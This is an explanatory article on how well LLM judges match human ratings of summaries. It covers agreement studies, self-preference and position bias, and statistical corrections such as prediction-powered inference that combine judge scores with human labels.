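*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgements of 11 models with human judgements from 20 datasets. The table shows results for three datasets of summaries and the six models that followed the answer format most reliably. The last column shows how well a single annotator matched the annotators' combined verdict.

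| Dataset | Measure | Six models | Single annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, four dimensions | Rank correlation | 0.19 to 0.54 | Not given |
| NewsRoom, four dimensions | Rank correlation | 0.36 to 0.59 | 0.62 |
| QAGS, factual consistency | Cohen's kappa | 0.13 to 0.72 | 0.74 |

The best models came close to a single annotator on NewsRoom and QAGS, even though the combined verdict includes that annotator's own answer, which favours the annotator. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results don't show the limits of current judges. Results also varied by dimension, with two Mixtral models leading on coherence and consistency, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 leading on verbosity. Bavaresco and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test a judge against human judgements on the particular task before using it.

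They also found that models matched non-experts better than experts. But the two groups had mostly judged different datasets, and the experts' tasks may have been harder. Narayanan made a cleaner comparison on the 1,600 SummEval summaries, correlating scores from Qwen2.5-32B, also a 2024 model, with those from both the experts and the crowd workers.

| Dimension | Judge and experts | One expert and the other two | Judge and crowd workers |
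|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.568 | 0.722 | 0.030 |
| Consistency | 0.605 | 0.934 | 0.025 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.794 | 0.028 |
| Relevance | 0.594 | 0.595 | 0.073 |

On relevance, the judge predicted the experts' scores as well as another expert did. It did worse on the other dimensions, though the table exaggerates the gap because the experts had seen each other's scores before revising their own. Both the judge's and the experts' scores were almost unrelated to the crowd workers' scores. Across six judges of increasing size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd workers never exceeded 0.06, so a stronger judge is unlikely to agree much better with the crowd workers.

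Liu and colleagues used more recent models. Before the main analysis, they checked how often each of the five judges ranked two summaries in the same order as most of the annotators did, which guessing would achieve 50 percent of the time.

| Dimension | Average of the five judges | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 81% | 79% to 84% |
| Faithfulness | 78% | 73% to 83% |
| Coherence | 75% | 72% to 78% |
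| Conciseness | 74% | 72% to 78% |

These judges matched people somewhat better on content than on style. Liu and colleagues also report rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.61 to 0.78, which look better than the percentages. Gemini's tau for coherence was 0.78, which would mean agreement on 89 percent of pairs if there were no ties, but it agreed on only 75 percent. Ties may explain part of the difference, and so may the fact that one measure used the annotators' average ranking and the other used their majority preference. The study doesn't show how often a single annotator would have agreed with the majority, so readers can't tell how close the judges came to human performance.

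### Self-preference, position and length

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. Liu and colleagues excluded each model's scores for its own summaries from their main results, then repeated the analysis with those scores included. With five judges, including a model's own score changes its average by one fifth of the difference between that score and the average of the other four. Multiplying the published changes by five therefore shows how many more points each model gave its own summaries than the other judges did:

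| Model | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-preference is most visible on coherence and conciseness, because it moved some models ahead of the human writers only on those two criteria. But the human writers' leads there were small to begin with. The extra points that models gave their own summaries were highest on faithfulness, at 0.71 on average. Some of these points may not reflect self-preference, since a judge that scores every summary generously would also give them. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare how each judge scored the other models' summaries.

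Position bias is a tendency to favour a summary because of its place in the prompt. Liu and colleagues shuffled the summaries separately for each sample and judge. As with annotators, shuffling reduces the bias in system averages, but the score of a single summary can still be biased. Researchers who need reliable individual scores can run the judge several times with different orders and average the results. With only two summaries, they can run both orders and record a tie when the winner changes.

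*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) lists length and order among the known biases of models that judge summaries. Scores from Narayanan's judge also varied with length, but length explained little of the difference between systems. The system that wrote a summary accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in the judge's scores, and 36.9 percent after adjusting for length.

### Why rankings are easier to match than scores

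An LLM judge can rank summaries somewhat correctly even when most of its scores differ from the experts'. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives an example from SummEval, where the experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86 percent of the summaries. Gemma 3 matched the experts' score on only 13 percent of summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25 percent, and when they differed, they usually scored lower. A program that always answered 5 would have matched on 86 percent but could not have distinguished better summaries from worse ones. The two judges' unrounded scores did distinguish them to some extent, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 with the experts' scores.

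Ranking whole systems is easier still because random errors average out. If a judge's error on a single summary has a standard deviation of one point, its error on the average of 250 summaries has a standard deviation of only 0.06. Song and colleagues compared automatic scores for faithfulness with human judgements on both levels:

| Method | Rank correlation for single summaries | Rank correlation for nine systems |
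|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, single words | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE, word pairs | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| FineSurE | 0.84 | 0.95 |

One version of ROUGE ranked the nine systems as well as FineSurE did, but it was nearly useless for finding unfaithful summaries. Readers would not see this difference if a study reported only the system-level correlation.

Systematic errors don't average out, so an automatic judge that ranks current systems correctly may fail on later ones. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, recall that developers in the DUC evaluations tuned their systems for ROUGE until its scores could no longer separate them from human writers, while human judges' scores for the systems hardly improved.

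### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a judge scores N summaries and people score a random sample of n. The corrected estimate of the average human score is:

estimate = judge's average over all N + average of (human score − judge's score) over the n labelled summaries

For example, an automatic judge gives 10,000 summaries an average of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 200 of them, people average 0.74 and the automatic judge averages 0.80. Its scores are therefore 0.06 too high on average, and the corrected estimate is 0.82 − 0.06 = 0.76. The human scores alone would give 0.74. The corrected estimate is higher because the automatic scores suggest that the 200 summaries were slightly worse than the rest.

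This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes/no labels, it is unbiased for samples of any size, meaning that its errors would average to zero over many repeated studies. The variance of the estimate is:

variance = σ_J² / N + σ_D² / n

Here σ_J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores, and σ_D is the standard deviation of the differences between the human and judge scores. The formula assumes the labelled summaries are not among the N, but this hardly matters when N is much larger than n. Without a judge, the variance would be σ_H² / n, where σ_H is the standard deviation of the human scores.

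When N is very large, the first term is close to zero. If the standard deviation is 0.40 for the human scores and 0.24 for the differences, each human label combined with the judge's scores is then as informative as (0.40/0.24)², or about 2.8, human labels used alone. The 200 labels are therefore as informative as about 556 used alone, and the standard error falls from 0.028 to 0.017. If the judge's scores also have a standard deviation of 0.40, including the first term lowers the ratio from 2.8 to 2.6. The ratio would be 1.8 if the judge had only 1,000 summaries to score.

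For yes/no labels, σ_D², the variance of the differences between the human and judge labels, equals the judge's error rate minus the square of its bias. Suppose 74 percent of claims are true and the judge is wrong about 10 percent of them, with a bias of 0.06. The human labels then have a variance of 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192, and the differences have a variance of 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.096, so each human label gives as much precision as about two would without the judge. But if 95 percent of claims are true, the variance of the human labels is only 0.048, and a judge with the same error rate would make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. This matters for current summaries because they contain few errors.

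The remedy is to give the judge less weight by multiplying all its scores by a number between 0 and 1, which researchers estimate from the data. With a weight of 0.5, the first example becomes 0.41 + (0.74 − 0.40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 leaves only the human average. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that, with enough data, this version is never less powerful than using the human labels alone. With very few labels it can be less powerful, so the paper's software requires at least 15. In simulations with biased and noisy judges, the software's nine corrected significance tests had false alarm rates close to the intended level.

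### Why the savings are often modest

Chaganty and colleagues tested a similar weighted correction before language models were commonly used to judge summaries. They collected about 10,000 judgements from crowd workers on news summaries and answers to questions. Their automatic scores were ROUGE and three other measures of similarity to a reference. The correction reduced the number of human judgements needed by only 7 to 13 percent. They also proved that no other unbiased method could guarantee a better result from the same automatic scores.

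Their formula explains why. If the automatic scores are free and available for a very large number of texts, one label is worth

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

uncorrected labels. ρ is the correlation between the automatic score and the average opinion of many annotators. γ measures annotator noise: the variance between annotators who judge the same text, divided by the variance in quality between texts. In their data, γ was 1.00 for ratings of a summary's overall quality. It was 0.36 when workers edited the summary and the researchers measured how much they had changed.

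| Correlation ρ | No annotator noise | γ = 0.36 | γ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.47 | 1.68 |
| 1.0 | Unlimited | 3.78 | 2.00 |

These ratings are so noisy that even a perfect automatic score could at most double the value of each human label. Editing is less noisy but costs $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15, so it would be the cheaper way to reach the same relative precision only if the automatic score were almost perfect.

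Model judges are better than ROUGE, but the value of 2.8 in the example is optimistic for ratings like those in SummEval. If the human and judge scores have equal standard deviations, a value of 2.8 requires a correlation of 0.82 on single summaries. Narayanan's judge had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' averages, which would make each label worth 1.2 to 1.6. Even these values may be too high, because the correlations cover 16 systems together. A correction for one system depends on how well the judge separates that system's good summaries from its bad ones, which is usually harder than separating summaries from different systems.

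### Choosing what people label

The correction works only if the labelled summaries are a random sample of those the judge scored. If annotators choose short summaries because they are quicker to read, the correction will measure the judge's error only on short summaries.

Researchers can sample some groups more heavily if they then weight each group's result by its share of all the summaries. Suppose the judge flags 10 percent of the 10,000 summaries as poor, and people label 100 random summaries from the flagged group and 100 from the rest. On average, people score the flagged summaries 0.21 higher than the judge does and the others 0.09 lower. The weighted correction is 0.1 × 0.21 − 0.9 × 0.09 = −0.06, which lowers the estimate from 0.82 to 0.76. A simple average over the 200 labels would give +0.06 and wrongly raise the estimate to 0.88.

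*Metric Match* selects summaries for a different purpose, to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. The software draws 20 random subsets and calculates how well the judge agrees with other models on each. It then picks the subset where this agreement is closest to that on the whole collection, and people label only that subset. The researchers tested five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, including SummEval, with 5 to 50 labels each. The average error was 18.7 percent lower than with random selection, so researchers would need about a third fewer labels for the same accuracy.

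In individual trials, however, the method beat random selection only 53.8 percent of the time. It probably helps mainly by avoiding unusually misleading subsets. Researchers shouldn't use a subset chosen this way to correct a judge's average, because it isn't a simple random sample.

The human labels must also measure the right quality. Narayanan found that which system wrote a summary explained only about 1 percent of the variation in SummEval's crowd scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18 to 34 percent for the expert scores. The usual reliability checks would not have revealed this problem, because the crowd averages were about as reliable as the experts'. Correcting an automatic judge to match the crowd would have given all 16 systems nearly the same score.

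Each system needs its own correction. If a judge overrates its own summaries by 0.10 and a competitor's by 0.02, subtracting the average of 0.06 from both still gives the judge's summaries an unfair advantage of 0.08. Researchers also need to recalculate the correction if they change the judge or its prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), by Zheng and colleagues, notes that scores for single answers are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge changes.

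### Whether people are still needed

The argument for replacing human annotators with a model is that a good model judge disagrees with people no more than they disagree with each other. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as two people agreed. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a more recent test outside summarization. Chance-corrected agreement between model judges and experts was 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 on three questions. Each value was within the range found between pairs of experts, so the researchers used the model judges to score the full benchmark. In the 2026 summarization study, the model judges reached the same overall verdict as the crowd workers.

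*AgentEval* (2025) offers weaker evidence. It presents model judges that take on the age, job and personality of real people, and argues that they could remove the need for human annotators. The test involved only ten people and 30 machine-written articles, so it could easily miss a real difference between human and model ratings. Yet the researchers planned to treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that the two matched.

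Model judges also do poorly on some qualities. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model and human readers rated stories on 11 subjective dimensions. Their ratings had a rank correlation above 0.30 on only one dimension, and the correlation for surprise was 0.01. This result may apply to ratings of how interesting or useful a summary is, but it provides little evidence about fact-checking, because faithfulness is less a matter of taste than surprise is.

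Even a judge that agrees with annotators as well as they agree with each other can't simply replace them. If a study uses only one judge, that judge's biases affect every score, just as a single annotator's would. In the worked example, the judge's scores were 0.06 too high, and scoring another million summaries would not have revealed the error.

Once researchers have shown that an automatic judge matches people on a particular task, they can have people label a random sample of each new system's summaries instead of every summary. The formula for statistical power gives the sample size. If the differences between human and automatic scores have a standard deviation of 0.24, detecting a bias of 0.06 with 80 percent power takes about 125 labels, or (2.8 × 0.24 / 0.06)². Detecting a bias of 0.02 takes about 1,130, so a small sample can't confirm that a judge is accurate enough to separate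 systems that are nearly tied.
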